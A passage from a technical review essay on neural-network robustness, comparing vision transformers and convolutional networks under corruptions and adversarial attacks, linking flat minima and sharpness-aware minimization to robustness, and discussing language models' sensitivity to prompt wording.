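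Vasudeva and colleagues suggest that low sensitivity could explain why transformers are more robust than convolutional networks. But transformers were also more robust to several weather and digital corruptions, whereas lowering their sensitivity further helped mostly with noise and blur. If low token-noise sensitivity were the whole explanation, I would expect lowering it to help with the same corruptions. It probably accounts for much of the transformers' advantage on noise and blur and less of it on other corruptions. To separate the effect of sensitivity from that of architecture, one could train a ResNet with the same penalty until its sensitivity equals that of ViT-small, then compare the two on every corruption.

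A model can also be too insensitive. When the right answer depends on a small detail, a model that ignores small details gets it wrong. This happened with the transformers that Peters and colleagues trained on noisy strings and tested on clean ones.

### Transformers against convolutional networks on unfamiliar images

The idea that vision transformers are more robust than convolutional networks predates the work on their sensitivity. Bhojanapalli and colleagues reported in 2021 that transformers handled corrupted and otherwise unusual images much better if they had been pretrained on a large enough data set, and Paul and Chen drew similar conclusions in 2022.

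Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, objected that such comparisons were unfair because they often set a ResNet-50 with 25 million parameters against a transformer with 86 million, and the two models differed in training data, training length and data augmentation. For their own comparison, they trained ResNet-50 and DeiT-S, a transformer with 22 million parameters, on ImageNet for 100 epochs. The two models were then equally accurate on ordinary photographs.

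They then looked for the training method that made ResNet-50 most robust. The best one changed the learning-rate schedule and added two augmentations from the transformer's training: RandAug, which applies random distortions, and Mixup, which blends pairs of images. The table uses three test sets. ImageNet-C contains images with common corruptions, and its score is an average error, so lower is better. ImageNet-A contains unaltered photographs of difficult scenes, and Stylized-ImageNet contains images that keep their overall shapes but not their original textures.

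| Test | ResNet-50, usual training | ResNet-50, best training | DeiT-S |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet accuracy | 76.9% | 75.7% | 76.8% |
| ImageNet-C error score | 57.9 | 52.3 | 48.0 |
| ImageNet-A accuracy | 3.2% | 6.3% | 12.2% |
| Stylized-ImageNet accuracy | 8.3% | 10.8% | 13.0% |

The table supports dividing the credit between training method and architecture more evenly than Bai and colleagues do. They call the training method's effect subtle and attribute the difference to the transformer's architecture. However, better training removed 57% of the gap on ImageNet-C and 53% on Stylized-ImageNet, though only 34% on ImageNet-A. The remaining gap is still substantial, and model size or ordinary accuracy cannot explain it.

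They also tried to transfer robustness from one architecture to the other by distillation, in which one network learns to imitate another's outputs. A ResNet-50 trained to imitate DeiT-S scored 54.2 on ImageNet-C, where lower is better, while its teacher scored 48.0. A DeiT-S trained to imitate a ResNet-50 scored 49.3, while its teacher scored 55.6. Each student's score was closer to that of the network with its own architecture than to its teacher's. This is good evidence that something in the design affects robustness, at least for these two networks.

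A larger ResNet reduces the gap but does not close it. After 300 epochs of training, DeiT-S had an ImageNet-C score of 42.8, compared with 50.3 for ResNet-50 and 45.8 for ResNet-101. ResNet-101 has twice as many parameters as DeiT-S and was about as accurate on ordinary photographs.

It is less clear that attention is responsible for this robustness. Bai and colleagues found that a hybrid, with a transformer on top of the early layers of a ResNet, was more robust than ResNet-50 on two of the tests and less robust than DeiT-S. But a transformer differs from a ResNet in more than attention. In a 2022 follow-up, Wang, Bai and colleagues added other features of transformers to convolutional networks. They divided the image into patches, let each convolution cover a wider area, and used fewer activation and normalization layers. The resulting networks had no attention and were at least as robust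 as transformers on unfamiliar images.

The dispute has changed little since then. Vasudeva and colleagues (2025) describe robustness as a known strength of transformers, citing the early comparisons but not the one by Bai and colleagues. The convolutional networks they test for robustness, ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121, also predate the newer designs. The evidence now supports the claim that transformers withstand common corruptions better than older convolutional networks of similar size and accuracy, but not that a network needs attention to do so.

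### Random damage and chosen damage

The results above all concern non-adversarial input corruption. Token-noise sensitivity is an average over patches and random noise, but an adversary can look for the patches and perturbations that do the most harm.

The CIFAR-10 measurements allow for a large gap between sensitivity to random noise and vulnerability to an adversary. For ViT-small, noise on a random patch changes the prediction 0.5% of the time, and an image has 64 patches. An adversary who chooses the patch but leaves the noise random could succeed anywhere from 0.5% of the time, if all patches matter equally, to 32%, if each image has a single patch that matters. For ResNet-18, the range is 8% to 100%. These measurements don't limit the success rate of an adversary who can also choose the patch's content.

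The difference is larger still when small changes can cover the whole image. Suppose a linear classifier adds up the $d$ numbers in an image with weights of equal size. Random errors largely cancel, so their combined effect grows like $\sqrt{d}$, while the effect of errors chosen to push the sum in the same direction grows like $d$. The chosen errors are therefore $\sqrt{d}$ times as harmful as random ones of the same size, or about 390 times for a 224 by 224 pixel color image. Real networks are not linear, but the calculation explains how a model can classify images correctly despite visible noise and still fail on a change too small to see.

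The early paper *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* (2021) nevertheless found that transformers also resisted adversarial perturbations better than convolutional networks did. Adding ten transformer blocks to one hybrid network raised its accuracy under attack from 12.9% to 20.8%. But a small pure transformer was more robust than a larger one, and pretraining on more data did not improve robustness.

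Bai and colleagues reproduced this advantage only for very weak perturbations. When no pixel value could change by more than 0.001 (on a scale from 0 to 1), the transformer DeiT-S kept an accuracy of 22.1% and ResNet-50 kept 17.8%. At the standard limit of 4/255 (about 0.016), where the changes are still hard to see, both fell to 0%.

Adversarial training, which trains the model on perturbed images instead of clean ones, does help. After it, DeiT-S classified 35.5% of perturbed images correctly at the standard limit, compared with 26.4% for ResNet-50. The gap came from the activation function. ResNet-50 used ReLU, whose slope jumps at zero, while DeiT-S used GELU, a smooth version of ReLU. With GELU, ResNet-50 also reached 35.5%. Chang and colleagues found that smoother activation functions also made a ResNet rely more on coarse features, so the two effects may be related. However, adversarial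 training lowered the accuracy of DeiT-S on ordinary photographs from 76.8% to 66.5%.

Bai and colleagues also tested adversarial patches covering up to a tenth of the image. These are the adversarial counterpart of noise in a single patch, which ViT-small withstood well. Without adversarial training, DeiT-S kept an accuracy of 47.7% and ResNet-50 only 19.7%. But DeiT-S was trained with CutMix, which pastes a piece of one image into another, so its training images already contained foreign patches. ResNet-50 reached 49.1% when trained with CutMix, and 52.4% with CutMix and RandAug together. A convolutional network can therefore learn to tolerate an adversarial patch at least as well as a transformer does.

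One reason to be cautious about all these comparisons is that an attack may fail more because it is weak than because the model is robust. The survey *Adventures of Trustworthy Vision-Language Models* (2023) argues that studies favorable to transformers used methods that did not account for differences in architecture. It also cites work that disputes the early comparisons as unfair, including a 2022 study by Pinto, Torr and Dokania that found no clear winner between transformers and modern convolutional networks such as ConvNeXt.

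### Flat minima and adversarial examples

Only a particular kind of flatness is more closely connected to adversarial robustness than average sensitivity is. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021), in *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, studied adversarial training, in which the loss on perturbed training images keeps falling but the loss on perturbed test images eventually starts to rise. They found that the minimum becomes much sharper as the test loss rises, so stopping early leaves the model in a flatter region. Variants of adversarial training that produced more robust models also ended in flatter minima. The flatness measures they used do not change when the weights are rescaled, which removes a common objection to such comparisons.

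However, the loss whose flatness they measured is the one on adversarially perturbed images. If $\delta$ is the perturbation of the input and $\nu$ that of the weights, their flatness concerns how much

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\max_{\delta} L(\theta + \nu,\; x + \delta)\right]$$

rises as $\nu$ moves away from zero. The theory of sensitive functions, SAM and the usual comparisons of architectures concern the ordinary loss, with $\delta = 0$. A correlation for the first kind of flatness is no evidence for the second.

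In a linear model with squared error, some settings of the weights are much more robust than others, though all are equally flat. The curvature of the loss depends only on the training inputs, so it is the same for every setting. But the most that an input perturbation of a given length can change the output is proportional to the length of the weight vector.

Flatness around a single example can also be misleading, because adversarial examples can lie in flat regions. Walter and colleagues reported in 2024 that as a perturbation pushes an image towards a wrong label, the loss around the image first becomes sharper, then becomes flat again once the label has changed.

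A simple classifier behaves in the same way. If it gives the correct label a probability $p$, computed with the logistic function from a weighted sum of the inputs $x$, then the curvature of the usual loss in the steepest direction is

$$p(1-p)\,\|x\|^2.$$

This is 0.001 times $\|x\|^2$ when the model is 99.9% sure of either the right or the wrong label, and 0.25 times $\|x\|^2$ when it is undecided. For a given input, the value therefore depends on how confident the model is, not on whether its answer is correct. Walter and colleagues concluded that flatness protects against attacks only when combined with a limit on how fast the function can change, such as a small Lipschitz constant. No large transformer yet has a useful limit of this kind.

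### Perturbing the weights or the inputs

Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) and adversarial training both look for the parameters with the lowest worst-case loss, but SAM perturbs the weights and adversarial training perturbs the inputs. *On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training* (2024) proposes treating the two as duals, which raises the possibility that SAM gives some adversarial robustness without adversarial training.

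How far this can go is visible in a linear classifier that decides by the sign of $\theta \cdot x$. The smallest changes to the weights and to the input that reverse its decision have the lengths

$$\frac{|\theta \cdot x|}{\|x\|} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{|\theta \cdot x|}{\|\theta\|}.$$

If the weight vector has a fixed length and all inputs are equally long, the distance the weights must move to change a prediction is proportional to the distance the input must move. But doubling all the weights doubles the first distance and leaves the second unchanged. SAM can therefore make a model more tolerant of changes to its weights by making them larger, without making it more tolerant of changes to its inputs. Chen and colleagues found larger weights after SAM, but the growth was too small to explain most of the flattening.

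Their vision transformer also became much more accurate on corrupted photographs. This is the best evidence in this area that a method aimed at flatness improves some kind of input robustness, though it covers only common corruptions, not attacks.

### Typos, paraphrases and the wording of prompts

Language models face a different kind of disturbance. People misspell words, rephrase questions and lay out prompts in different ways, and a good model should give the same answer each time. Several studies from 2023 and 2024 found that models often did not:

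- Sclar and colleagues changed only the format of prompts, such as the separators, spacing and capital letters. For the language model LLaMA-2-13B, the accuracy on one task could differ by as much as 76 percentage points between formats with the same meaning.
- Zhu and colleagues altered the instructions in prompts on purpose to cause errors. Replacing words lowered performance by more than 30% on average, and changing single characters, as a typo does, was less damaging.
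- Mizrahi and colleagues paraphrased the instructions for 39 tasks and tested 20 models. The paraphrases changed the models' scores and also their ranking.

The models in these studies are several generations older than the frontier models of 2026, so the figures are a poor guide to how large the problem is today. But the studies establish that a transformer can be very fragile to changes in wording. This needs an explanation, because transformers as a class are supposed to have low sensitivity.

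One problem is that the usual measures of sensitivity add random noise to the vector of one token, which resembles neither a typo nor a paraphrase. A typo often splits a familiar word into several unfamiliar tokens, which also shifts every later token to a new position. A paraphrase changes many tokens at once, in a coordinated way.

Haris and colleagues also found that some tokens have much more influence than others. Average sensitivity over 256 tokens could be low even if changing one of the few important tokens regularly changed the answer. The first and last tokens had the most influence, so changing the opening or closing words of a prompt should be most likely to change the answer. This would be easy to test.

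Sensitivity counts every change in the output as equally bad, but a language model should respond to some small changes in its input. Adding "not" to a film review should reverse the model's verdict, while replacing "film" with "movie" should leave it unchanged. A model that ignores both edits has lower sensitivity than one that handles both correctly. People want a language model to have low sensitivity to changes that preserve meaning, but sensitivity is averaged over random perturbations, which rarely preserve it. For the same reason, rewarding a model for giving the same answer after random token replacements, as Haris and colleagues do, does not necessarily make it more tolerant of paraphrases.

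Some researchers have connected wording to sensitivity or flatness, but only by comparing prompts. Lu, Schuff and Gurevych found in 2023 that prompts to which a model's output was more sensitive tended to give lower accuracy. In the same year, Shen and colleagues measured how much a model's output for a given prompt changed under small random changes to the parameters. They got better accuracy by combining existing criteria for choosing prompts with a preference for those where the output changed little. Together, these results suggest that sensitivity and sharpness can help identify unreliable prompts.

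Neither result shows whether a model in a flatter minimum, or one with lower token-noise sensitivity, is more robust to rewording in general. Testing this would require comparing many models on the same sets of paraphrases, with their accuracy held roughly equal. Checkpoints of an open model such as OLMo-2 would suit this well, because its sharpness changes during training while its architecture stays the same.
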